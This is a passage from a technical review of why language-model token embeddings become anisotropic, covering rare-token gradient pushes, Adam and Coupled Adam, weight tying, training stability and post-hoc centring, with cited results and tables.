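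Machina and Mercer examined the sizes of b and g in the final layer normalization of the Pythia models. In the larger, more isotropic models, b was small, both in absolute terms and relative to g, and it stayed small during training while g grew steadily. In the 70-million-parameter model, both grew as the output table lost its isotropy. Machina and Mercer conclude that the large models optimize this layer for isotropy, but they don't claim to know whether the layer or the table drives the change. A later model they mention has separate input and output tables and no final layer normalization but is still much less isotropic than Pythia, so layer normalization can't be the only source of anisotropy.

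The theorem also doesn't specify a single direction. Gao and colleagues prove that the uniformly negative directions form a convex set, and they expect unseen tokens to gather inside it, but that set can be very wide. If the hidden states fill a cone extending 20 degrees from its axis in every direction, any direction within 70 degrees of the opposite axis is uniformly negative, so two unseen tokens could both be ideally placed while pointing almost 140 degrees apart. Explaining why they end up close together requires looking at the path training takes as well as the optimum.

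### From absent tokens to rare ones

Most tokens do occur, if rarely. In the English–German data that Gao and colleagues used, over 90% of the tokens have a frequency below one in a thousand, and even *is* accounts for only about 1% of the text. To cover rare tokens, they split the loss into two parts. If ε is the share of sentences that contain the token, the total loss is (1 − ε)f + εg, where f is the loss on sentences without the token and g the loss on sentences with it. On the sentences without it, a rare token is in the same position as one that never occurs. Their third theorem limits how far the best vector for the total loss can be from the best vector for f alone:

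squared distance ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β)).

Here B limits the size of g, β limits how strongly g can curve downwards, and α is the least upward curvature of f in any direction. The bound requires ε < α/(α + β). Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their versions of f are nearly identical and their best vectors should be close together.

The theorem's bound depends heavily on α. If α, β and B are all 1 and the token occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, the distance is at most 0.06. With α at 0.01, the bound rises to 0.67, and for a token in one sentence out of a hundred the theorem gives no bound. A small α is realistic because f flattens out as the vector moves away from the hidden states, which is also why its optimum lay at infinity. Most of the curvature must therefore come from whatever penalty on long vectors the training uses.

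Machina and Mercer object to the whole approach because training does not necessarily reach an optimum, since gradient descent takes a limited number of steps on small batches of text. The gradient above supports their objection. Each push on an unseen token is proportional to the token's probability, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the token's score falls by 1, so the token moves more slowly the farther it has gone. The theorem also treats the hidden states as fixed, but in practice they change along with the embedding table.

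### The cosine penalty

Gao and colleagues proposed to widen the cone by adding the average cosine to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + γ × (sum of cosines over all ordered pairs of different tokens) / N²,

where N is the number of tokens and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They used γ = 1 and found that the exact value made little difference. Their reasoning was that a smaller sum of cosines puts a lower ceiling on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines. The eigenvalues always add up to N, so if the largest one shrinks, the others must grow, and the vectors make fuller use of the available dimensions.

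By the shortcut for the background cosine in the previous section, with ū again as the average unit vector, the penalty simplifies to

γ(|ū|² − 1/N).

Since 1/N is constant, the penalty only shortens the average unit vector. Once the vectors have no common direction, it has no effect on how they are arranged. For example, the four vectors on a line from the first section, (2,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−2,0), already have the lowest possible penalty, although they use only one of the two dimensions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the cosine penalty.

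It did improve results, however. Gao and colleagues added it to AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, and tested it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss (lower is better), fell from 66.0 to 65.2 in the basic set-up, from 65.8 to 64.1 with fine-tuning, and from 52.0 to 50.0 with a cache of recent words. In translation, the base transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for English to German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German to English. A larger transformer gained 0.54 BLEU. The embeddings now surrounded the origin in a two-dimensional projection.

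These gains are consistent but modest, and Gao and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. The gains still suggest that a strong common direction somewhat harms models of this kind.

### The common enemies effect

Another explanation comes from the gradient. In the common enemies effect, the embedding of every incorrect token moves away from the same hidden state at each training step. Although the hidden state changes from step to step, two rare tokens receive almost the same series of pushes, which accumulate in both embeddings. This explanation doesn't require an optimum at infinity, a single direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden state, or hidden states that stay fixed during training.

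How much these pushes add up depends on the hidden states. If a token has about the same probability p at two positions with hidden states (3,1) and (3,−1), the two pushes add up to −p(6,0). The part that the hidden states share remains, and the rest cancels. With hidden states (1,0) and (−1,0), the pushes cancel completely. Machina and Mercer object that a batch contains many positions, and if their hidden states spread evenly in all directions, the pushes counteract each other. They add that the pushes are small wherever the model predicts confidently, because the incorrect tokens then share little probability.

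So the effect needs hidden states with a common component, which training can strengthen once it exists. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is the probability-weighted average of all output vectors minus the correct token's vector. Gradient descent therefore moves the hidden state towards the correct token's vector and away from that average. If many incorrect tokens' vectors have drifted to one side, hidden states tend to move to the other, which makes the next pushes on those vectors more alike. Machina and Mercer describe this process in Pythia-70M, whose anisotropy "snowballs" later in training.

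A rough calculation shows why rare tokens should drift most. At the start of training, every token has a probability of about 1/V at every position, however often it occurs. In the CNN corpus from the previous section, nearly 15,000 tokens cover 98% of the text, so the other half of BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 shares the remaining 2%. A typical token in that half makes up one in 750,000 of the text but starts with a probability of one in 30,000, so its pushes outweigh its pulls by about 25 to 1. If the hidden states are similar to each other, the imbalance lasts until the token's average probability has fallen to its real frequency. Its score must drop by about 3.2 (the natural logarithm of 25) for this to happen, if the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated scores stays the same. A token that never occurs has no such balance point, so the pushes on it weaken but never stop.

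BERT allows a test of this because its vocabulary includes 994 unused placeholder tokens, which were never inputs or correct answers in training. Every gradient that reached their vectors pushed them away from a hidden state, so they are a good marker of the direction in which such pushes alone move a vector. The vocabulary is ordered roughly by frequency, so a token's position indicates how common it is. In BERT-base-uncased, the average cosine between the unused tokens and very frequent ones, at positions 2,000 to 3,000, is 0.27. It rises quickly after that and reaches 0.63 for rare tokens at positions 28,500 to 29,500. The model's mean-norm ratio of 0.67 implies an average cosine of about 0.45 between pairs of tokens, so frequent tokens are less similar to the unused ones than an average pair is to each other, and rare tokens are more similar. RoBERTa has no such placeholders, but the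 last 1,000 tokens in its vocabulary show a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that pushes away from hidden states have shaped the rare tokens' vectors. It doesn't distinguish the common enemies effect from the theorem of Gao and colleagues, because both imply that rare tokens end up near tokens that never occur.

Machina and Mercer found no steady decline in isotropy in the Pythia models, although one would be expected if the pushes simply accumulated. Two of the three output tables they followed partly recovered from an early drop. In the 70-million-parameter model, the average cosine between final hidden states rose sharply during the middle third of training, around the time the output table began its second decline in isotropy. In the 410-million-parameter model, the same cosine fell for the first two thirds of training, then rose, then fell again.

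The timing in the smallest model is consistent with feedback between the hidden states and the embedding table, but it can't show which changed first. The early drop would fit the calculation above, in which the imbalance is greatest before the model has learned how common each token is. But that calculation doesn't explain the recovery, and Machina and Mercer say it is still an open question what causes either the early drop or the later turn towards anisotropy.

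### Freezing the rare tokens

Correlations with frequency don't show whether rare tokens are only the worst affected or also degrade the other tokens' embeddings. Yu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested this by intervening in training. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia, and divided the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30% of tokens), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. In two-dimensional projections from early in training, the rare group moved away from the other embeddings first, and the other groups followed.

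Yu and colleagues then trained the model again with the rare tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values, and in further runs froze them only up to a certain step. Whenever the rare vectors began to train, their I(W) fell steeply. The I(W) of the frequent tokens fell afterwards, and the cosine between rare and frequent tokens rose. The decline followed the unfreezing at whichever step they chose, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of events in a single ordinary run.

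To find out which part of the training signal was responsible, they divided the gradient for a rare token into three parts:

- (a) pulls towards hidden states where this token is correct
- (b) pushes away from hidden states where a token outside the rare group is correct
- (c) pushes away from hidden states where a rare token is correct

The experiments always kept part (a) and removed the other parts separately or together. The table compares ordinary training with full freezing and with removing only part (c).

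| Measure | Ordinary training | Rare vectors frozen | Part (c) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(W), frequent tokens | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| I(W), medium tokens | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| I(W), rare tokens | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| I(W), all tokens | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 16.58 | 16.48 | 16.61 |
| Perplexity, medium tokens | 224 | 234 | 220 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 814 | 3,018 | 645 |
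| Perplexity, all tokens | 20.77 | 20.78 | 20.76 |

We learn little from the frozen rare tokens' score of 0.83, because their vectors still have their random initial values. The frequent and medium tokens are more informative, because they trained normally and still became far more isotropic. I(W) depends on the absolute length of the mean vector, as the previous section explained, so the scores don't measure how much the angles changed. But they do show that the rare tokens' movement affects the whole embedding table.

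Freezing does not solve the problem, because it nearly quadruples perplexity on rare tokens. Overall perplexity barely changes, because rare tokens make up so little of the text. It barely changes even though isotropy improves greatly, which suggests that the cone had little effect on average prediction in this model.

When Yu and colleagues removed part (c), the embedding table stayed about as anisotropic as before. Removing part (b) instead improved isotropy and made perplexity on rare tokens almost ten times lower. They conclude that pushes from the hidden states of more common tokens are the main cause of the degeneration. This fits the common enemies effect, since those tokens make up nearly all of the text.

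When Yu and colleagues removed part (b), perplexity improved on rare tokens but rose from 224 to 241 on medium tokens. Part (b) trains the model not to predict a rare token where a common one belongs. Perplexity on rare tokens is measured only at positions where a rare token is correct, so any excess probability they receive elsewhere raises the perplexity of the other groups instead.

### Weakening the pushes instead of removing them

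Their practical method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens these pushes according to how rare a token is. It counts how often each token appeared during the last K training steps, where K is the number of steps in one pass through the data. A token counts as rare if its average number of appearances per step is below a threshold, which Yu and colleagues varied from 0.01 to 0.05. For a rare token, the method multiplies part (b) of the gradient by this average. With a threshold of 0.03, for example, a token that appeared 20 times in 1,000 steps would count as rare and receive only 2% of the usual push.

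A second gate weakens part (c) for tokens that are rarer than the average rare token, because even a fairly rare token is common compared with them. The pulls of part (a) and the gradient that trains the hidden states keep their full strength.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 medium architecture, trained from scratch on WikiText-103. I(W) rose from 0.377 to 0.813. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model predicted 345 different rare tokens, up from 91 and somewhat above the 300 in the human text. The excess may be a mild form of the problem described above, where rare tokens get more probability than they should.

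The gate on part (b) accounts for most of the improvement in I(W). Without that gate, I(W) was 0.367, slightly below its value under ordinary training. I(W) was still 0.701 without the gate on part (c), and 0.752 when a fixed list of rare tokens replaced the running count.

The vectors also agreed better with human judgements of how similar two words are. The rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) rose from 33.6 to 55.1 on the MEN collection of word pairs and from 35.5 to 65.5 on the RG65 collection. On two other collections it rose by 9 and 4 points. Yu and colleagues scored the pairs by cosine but did not try centring the ordinary table first, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required a change in training. In English-to-German translation, the method scored 28.70 BLEU with the base transformer and 29.81 with the larger one, against 28.38 and 28.94 for the cosine penalty.

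Treating the rare tokens gave better translation results than penalizing the whole embedding table, though by only 0.32 points for the base transformer. In language modelling, I(W) more than doubled without any change in overall perplexity. That is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' claim that the cone severely limits what a model can express, unless the limits mostly affect rare tokens, which contribute little to perplexity averaged over running text.

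### Why the pushes alone can't move the mean

The pushes explain why rare tokens drift together, but not why the mean of the output table moves away from the origin. Probabilities add up to 1, so in every step of plain gradient descent the pushes on the incorrect tokens exactly balance the pull on the correct one. In the toy example, the pushes have weights of 0.70, 0.01 and 0.03, which add up to the pull's weight of 0.74. If rare tokens drift one way, frequent tokens should move the other way, and the mean should stay where it began.

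In real tables, the pushes and pulls don't balance. BERT-base-uncased has a mean vector about two thirds as long as its average row, and even its very frequent tokens have a cosine of 0.27 with the unused ones, where we would expect a negative value in a balanced table. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the imbalance to Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, which rescales each token's update separately so that the updates no longer add up to zero.

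## How the optimizer and weight tying decide which table shifts

A single training step with three tokens is enough to see how Adam's rescaling moves the mean of an output table.

### One step with three tokens

At a hidden state h, the softmax gradients from the previous section add up, over the whole vocabulary, to

(p_1 + … + p_V)h − h = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same is true of a batch, which averages such gradients over many positions. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the rows therefore add up to zero too. The mean vector stays where the random initial values put it, very close to the origin, although individual rows can travel a long way. Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a weighted sum of past ones, makes no difference, because each past gradient also adds up to zero over the vocabulary.

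Adam keeps two running averages for every number in the table. One, m, averages the number's recent gradients g. The other, v, averages their squares and goes by the name of second moment:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1. Adam then changes the number by −η m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Both averages start at 0, so Adam scales them up early in training to compensate. On the first step this correction makes m equal to g and v equal to g², so the change is −η g/|g|, which has size η whether the gradient is large or small.

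Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The table lists how far each token's vector moves, in multiples of the learning rate, along a coordinate where h is 1. A later paragraph explains the last column.

| Token | Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam, first step | Coupled Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.36 |
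| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | −1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.34 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With one correct token and two incorrect ones, gradient descent leaves the mean embedding unchanged because the incorrect tokens' gradients add up to cancel the correct token's. Adam moves each incorrect token's embedding a full step even though its gradient is smaller than the correct token's, so the mean moves by −1/3 of a step. With one correct token in a vocabulary of 50,000, the mean would move almost a whole step in the same direction.

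Where h is negative, all the signs reverse, so the mean moves away from the hidden state in every coordinate. Like the common enemies effect, this drift builds up over many steps only if the hidden states share a component.

### Second moments follow token frequency

After the first step, the size of a token's update depends on its history. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk measured the second moments of the embeddings at several points during training and found them roughly proportional to how often each token occurs. A proportional fit explained about 85% of the variance on average. Adam divides by the square root of the second moment, v, so if one token is 10,000 times as common as another, Adam scales the common token's updates down by a factor of about 100 relative to the rarer token's.

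Early in training, rare tokens are pushed away from the hidden states far more than they are pulled toward them, as calculated in the previous section. Frequent tokens are pulled more than they are pushed, and under plain gradient descent the net push and net pull cancel. Adam enlarges the net push on rare tokens and shrinks the net pull on frequent ones, so the total update points away from the hidden states and moves the mean embedding in that direction.

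### Coupled Adam

Coupled Adam, the Stollenwerks' remedy, changes one line of the Adam algorithm. After computing the second moments, it replaces each token's value with the average over the whole vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. Every token then has the same step-size factor, so the updates add up to zero again, but the factor still adapts to the general size of the gradients. In the three-token example, the squared gradients are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01. Their average is 0.087, whose square root is 0.294, and dividing the gradients by 0.294 gives the last column of the table.

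They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture at 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, with three runs per setting. They also trained models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, once per setting. Coupled Adam updated only the embeddings, and standard Adam updated all other parameters. The word-similarity column below gives the correlation with human ratings (times 100), averaged over four collections of word pairs.

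| Parameters and training tokens | Optimizer | Loss | I(W) | Mean-norm ratio | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | Adam | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 57 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | Adam | 2.257 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 55 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.273 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 66 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Adam | 2.131 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 54 |
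| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 67 |

In the smallest model, Coupled Adam almost removed the shift and lowered the loss by 0.06. With standard Adam, the shift grew during training. The mean-norm ratio rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion, while the word-similarity score fell from 15 to 9 to 5.

The effect on prediction is much less clear at 2.6 billion parameters. Coupled Adam did slightly worse when trained on 52 billion tokens and slightly better on 210 billion. A difference of 0.002 between two single runs could easily be chance. The Stollenwerks attribute the worse result to larger batches, which left fewer training steps for the same amount of text.

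The word-similarity gains are large, but as with those of Yu and colleagues, centring the ordinary table might have achieved much of the improvement. The size of the common component alone can't explain the score of 5, because adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change a correlation. The low score must come from a common component that is stronger in some tokens than in others, as we would expect if rare tokens drift furthest.

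Another of their experiments gives the most direct evidence that Adam is responsible for the shift. They trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model by gradient descent with momentum and kept Adam for everything else. After 20 billion tokens, the mean vector had a length of 0.01, compared with 2.14 under standard Adam. The loss was 3.00, between those of standard and Coupled Adam. They had to search for a suitable learning rate for the embeddings, and the best was 400 times the ordinary one.

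They also varied the step size of Coupled Adam by multiplying the shared second moment by powers of two. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, I(W) fell from 0.97 with the smallest steps to 0.01 with the largest. The table trained with the largest steps still has almost no cone, with a mean-norm ratio of 0.06. Its I(W) is low because of its scale. The mean has a length of 1.32, so the average row length is about 22. Across all step sizes, the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99 and the word-similarity score between 55 and 58.

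Coupled Adam didn't keep the mean exactly in place. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, the mean vector reached a length of 0.49. The zero-sum argument covers only the gradients from the output layer. A tied table also receives gradients from its use as an input table, and these need not sum to zero. The Stollenwerks suggest that these input gradients cause the remaining shift, but they did not test this. The shift was smaller when they used smaller steps, which fits their suggestion but also fits other causes, such as accumulated rounding errors.

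### Which optimizers keep the mean in place

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, a preprint from the end of September, extends the zero-sum argument to other optimizers. These keep the mean of an output table where it started:

- gradient descent, with or without momentum
- Shampoo and Muon, which transform the whole matrix of gradients at once
- Coupled Adam.

Adam, RMSProp, AMSGrad and Adafactor, which rescale updates using past squared gradients, all move the mean embedding. Lion and sign descent also move it, because they keep only the sign of each entry in the update.

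Muon's momentum is a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and each column sums to zero over the tokens. Muon multiplies this matrix on the right by another matrix, so each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones and also sums to zero. Shampoo, another matrix method, also mixes the rows, but in a way that preserves the zero sum.

Developers who train a model with Muon usually apply it only to the hidden layers and train the output table with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The fact that a model "was trained with Muon" is therefore no reason to expect a centred output table.

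For optimizers that rescale each entry separately, Kar derives exactly how far the mean moves at each step. In any one coordinate,

change in the mean = −η × (covariance between momentum and scaling factor),

with the covariance taken over the vocabulary. In the three-token example, the gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and Adam's scaling factors are 1/0.4, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1. The products are −1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1/3. The average gradient is 0, so the covariance is also 1/3, and the mean moves by −η/3, as before. In a long training run, a token that hasn't occurred for a while has a gradient along h and a small second moment, hence a large scaling factor. Thousands of such tokens make the covariance positive wherever h is usually positive.

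Kar tested this grouping of optimizers by training a simple classifier for 300 steps with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. The optimizers that should preserve the mean output vector changed it by less than 10^−15, which is rounding error. The others moved it by 0.36 to 1.4. The learning rates differed, so these distances don't rank the optimizers, but they clearly separate the two groups.

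### When the shift changes nothing

Adding the same vector u to every row of an output table leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as in the toy table. Kar proves that the shift also has no effect on the rest of training. The gradient for a row depends only on the probabilities and the hidden state, so it stays the same. The gradient passed back into the network is the probability-weighted average of all rows minus the correct token's row, and u cancels in the subtraction.

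Subtracting the output table's mean embedding from every row after each training step does not change the model's predictions, provided that the input and output tables are untied, there is no weight decay, arithmetic is exact and the loss depends only on the probabilities. Two runs with the same data and random starting point, one with this subtraction and one without, have the same probabilities and gradients at each step. Adam therefore makes the same updates in both, so the output tables differ only by a common vector and all other parameters stay identical throughout training.

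The drift can still be large. Kar trained a small untied language model on artificial text with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred. The average score over the vocabulary ended at −46.8 with Adam at β₂ = 0.95, and at 0 with gradient descent or Coupled Adam. Weight decay reduced the drift to −16.0.

A narrow cone in an untied output table is therefore poor evidence that the model predicts badly, at least when the cone comes from displacement. If Coupled Adam improves the loss, that doesn't prove the shift was harmful, because sharing the second moments has another effect besides changing the shift.

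Kar mainly studies that other effect. When a rare token is the correct one, its large gradient makes v jump, so Adam divides the large pull by a large number. v then decays over the long gap before the token next occurs, so Adam divides the small pushes during that gap by smaller and smaller numbers. As a result, the pushes have too much effect, and training settles with the token's probability below its true frequency.

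Kar solves a simplified case exactly, using RMSProp (Adam without the averaging in m) and a token that occurs at regular intervals. If q is the token's frequency and B the number of tokens in a batch, the ratio of its predicted probability to its frequency is close to

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB),

when the intervals are long. The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1 and only 0.03 at κ = 10. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4,096 tokens per batch, κ is above 1 for every token rarer than about one in 82,000. When Kar let tokens arrive at random, as they do in real text, the formula understated the bias for large κ.

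Centring doesn't correct this bias, because the bias affects rare tokens differently from common ones. In the small language model, the divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution was 0.228 with Adam, 0.124 with Coupled Adam and 0.094 with gradient descent. The output table was untied and had no weight decay, so the shift of its mean can't account for the difference. Kar doesn't isolate the contribution of rare tokens. The bias may matter less when pretraining large models, where a batch contains millions of tokens and κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare ones. Fine-tuning with small batches is more susceptible to the bias.

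### When the shift destabilizes training

Drift of the output table can do harm even in an untied model, because computers round numbers. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, start from the fact that the average score at a position equals μ·h, where μ is the mean output embedding and h is the hidden state. If μ is long and has a consistent angle with the hidden states, all the scores lie far from zero, where rounding errors are larger.

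Their example has eleven scores, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The softmax gives the first token a probability of 0.142. They trained in BF16, a 16-bit format with no values between 128 and 129, so 128.5 rounds to 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. Subtracting the average before rounding would turn the scores into about 0.45 and −0.05, which BF16 can represent with only tiny errors. Repeated rounding errors can make training diverge, with scores growing until the model stops learning.

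They propose two ways to keep the output table centred during training. One subtracts μ from every row after each step. The other adds a penalty of λ|μ|² to the loss, with λ = 0.0001. They compared these with three existing methods:

- weight decay
- z-loss, which adds a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator
- soft-capping, which squeezes every score s into a fixed range by replacing it with 30·tanh(s/30).

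To provoke instability with little compute, Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters, with and without weight tying, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method, they measured how far the loss was above that method's best loss and averaged this gap over the learning rates. For the untied model with 221 million parameters, the average gap was 0.41 without any countermeasure, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping and about 0.06 with either centring method. Results for tied models were similar.

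Whether a given run diverges is partly luck, so they treat the two centring methods and soft-capping as equally good, and all three as better than z-loss. In the models without a countermeasure, the mean vector and the average score both grew sharply at high learning rates. Centring removes the shift and little else, and it stabilized training, so the shift is a credible cause of the divergence. But soft-capping worked just as well without removing the shift, so the damage seems to come from large scores. At lower learning rates, training converged without any countermeasure. The experiments used small models and extreme learning rates as a stand-in for large runs, and they don't show how often the shift causes trouble at the learning rates developers choose.

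In a tied table, subtracting μ also changes the network's input, so the guarantee that nothing else changes no longer applies.

### How a tied input table acquires the shift

In an untied model, the input table gets its gradients through the rest of the network rather than directly from the softmax, and only the rows for tokens in the batch receive them. These gradients need not sum to zero, so the table's mean can move, but no gradient pushes the tens of thousands of absent tokens in the same direction at every step. This fits the measurements of Pythia, whose separate input tables are nearly isotropic at every size.

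A tied table receives the sum of both sets of gradients. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied models with similar untied ones to find out which set shapes the table. One pair was the tied February 2024 version and the untied July 2024 version of OLMo-1B, a language model with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. The two versions share an architecture but used different editions of the training data. The other pair was GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is untied.

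The coordinates of two separately trained models are unrelated, so the raw cosine between the two vectors for the same token is about 0. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from one table to the other and then averaged the cosine over all tokens. They also tried restricting the map to a rotation.

| Untied table compared with the tied table | OLMo, linear map | OLMo, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation |
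|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output table | 0.719 | 0.669 | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| Input table | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.507 | 0.376 |

The tied table resembles an untied output table more than an untied input table in every comparison. Part of the gap may come from the shift itself, because if two tables both have a long mean vector, a map that aligns the means raises the cosine for every token, even if the residuals have little in common. Lopardo and colleagues also compared the tokens' nearest neighbours, which are less sensitive to a common component, and the tied table was again closer to the output table.

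Measurements during training support this. By step 20,000, the output vectors of the untied OLMo model had turned much further from their random starting values than the input vectors had. The average cosine between a row and its starting value was 0.56 in the output table and 0.87 in the input table. Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients from the input and output sides separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the total, measured by gradient length.

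In their final test, they multiplied the gradients from the input side by 5 and trained for 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. The tied table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, and other multipliers gave the same trend, but the changes are very small and come from single runs.

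Gradient length does not easily explain the size of the change. If the input side normally supplies 30% of the total, multiplying it by 5 should raise its share to about 68%, yet the table still looked far more like an output table. This is probably because the output side updates every token's row at every step, while the input side updates only the rows of tokens in the batch. A rare token gets no input gradient at most steps, so multiplying that gradient by 5 has no effect on its row at those steps.

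Lopardo and colleagues measured alignment rather than the length of the mean vector, so they don't show directly that tying passes the shift on to the input table. This can be inferred from their result, though, because the zero-sum argument and Adam's rescaling apply to the output gradients of tied and untied tables alike, and a tied model uses the same table for input. The tied GPT-2-style models in the Coupled Adam experiments do have shifted input tables, with mean-norm ratios of up to 0.82.

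The shift in a tied table can affect predictions because it adds the same vector to every token entering the network, but how much harm this does is uncertain. Lopardo and colleagues trained a simple translator for each layer of the two OLMo models to turn its hidden states into next-token predictions. At the input, these predictions differed from the model's final ones by 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed in later layers. They acknowledge that the later layers may compensate for the difference. Multiplying the input gradients by 5 did not consistently improve performance on downstream tasks.

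Small models are most likely to have tied tables, because tying saves the largest share of their parameters. The two tables hold 73% of all parameters in Pythia-70M, against 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Qwen3 models have tied tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate tables from 8 billion upwards. A common component in the input vectors should therefore be more common in small models than in large ones.

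### Untied models that still have a cone

Machina and Mercer suspect that the large Pythia models are so isotropic because their input and output tables are separate, but some of their measurements don't fit this explanation. GPT-NeoX-20B, the similar model with a less isotropic output table, also has separate tables, and so do the two smallest Pythia models, whose output tables had the worst scores of all the models compared. Machina and Mercer call for a controlled experiment that varies only whether the tables are tied.

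The Adam-based account makes such cases less surprising. Untying keeps the softmax pushes away from the input table, but the output table still receives all of them, and Adam still rescales them. Stollenwerk and colleagues saw this effect in their untied models, where the mean output vector grew long at high learning rates. Pythia's nearly isotropic input tables are good evidence for the role of tying, but untying doesn't explain why its output tables are also fairly isotropic.

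The learning rate could explain the difference between small and large Pythia models, because the shift was larger at higher learning rates and developers usually choose lower ones for larger models. It does not obviously explain the result for GPT-NeoX-20B, which is larger than any Pythia model. Some of the difference may also arise because I(W) depends on scale.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

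Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured hidden states, so their results conflict less with Machina and Mercer's than the title *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* suggests. They found high average cosines in at least one layer of models that read characters or bytes, which have no large vocabulary of rare tokens, and of most speech and image transformers they tried. Two image models showed hardly any anisotropy. An untrained transformer layer already made its inputs slightly more similar to each other. During the training of a BERT model, the vectors that attention compares, called queries and keys, drifted along common directions, which let attention concentrate on fewer positions. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they showed correlations, not causes, and the exceptions make "inherent" too strong a word. The rows of an input table haven't passed through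 any attention layer, so the findings are compatible with an isotropic input table. The two papers also partly agree on hidden states, since Machina and Mercer found high average cosines in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, though the average fell to 0.14 by the end of the network.

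## Correcting an embedding table after training

Coupled Adam and centring during training only help people who train models. Someone with a finished model can correct a copy of its embedding table without changing the model. The corrections range from subtracting one vector to rescaling every direction in the space, and the stronger ones distort or discard more of the table's contents.

### Centring

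The mildest correction subtracts the mean vector from every row:

w′ = w − μ.

This leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, and adding μ back restores the original table.

If all rows have the same length and lie at the same angle to μ, centring changes a raw cosine c to

(c − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the background cosine. In a table like RoBERTa-large's, with b = 0.33, a raw cosine of 0.50 becomes 0.25. In one like Qwen3-32B's, with b = 0.02, it becomes 0.49, so centring hardly matters there. The formula also keeps all pairs in the same order. Centring can therefore only change which pairs look most similar if tokens differ in length or in how far they have drifted along μ.

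Rare tokens drift further than frequent ones. Centring therefore subtracts too much from tokens that drifted less than average and too little from those that drifted more, which can leave the two groups on opposite sides of the origin. In projections of RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 embeddings, tokens of similar frequency still lie close together after centring, so a high cosine in a centred table may reflect frequency rather than meaning.

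The mean should come from the whole table. Centring the embeddings of 20 animal names on their own mean also removes whatever the animals have in common, so their average pairwise cosine drops to roughly −1/19 however alike they are.

### Centring scaled to each vector's length

Scaled centring subtracts more from longer rows:

w′ = w − |w|ū,

where ū is again the average of the unit vectors. The idea is that rare tokens have longer vectors and have drifted furthest, so they should lose the most. Because w′ = |w|(w/|w| − ū), the method amounts to dividing each row by its length, centring the resulting unit vectors and then restoring the lengths.

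The two kinds of centring treat the toy table from the first section quite differently.

| Token | Original | Centred | Scaled centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.08, 1) |
| B | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.08, −1) |
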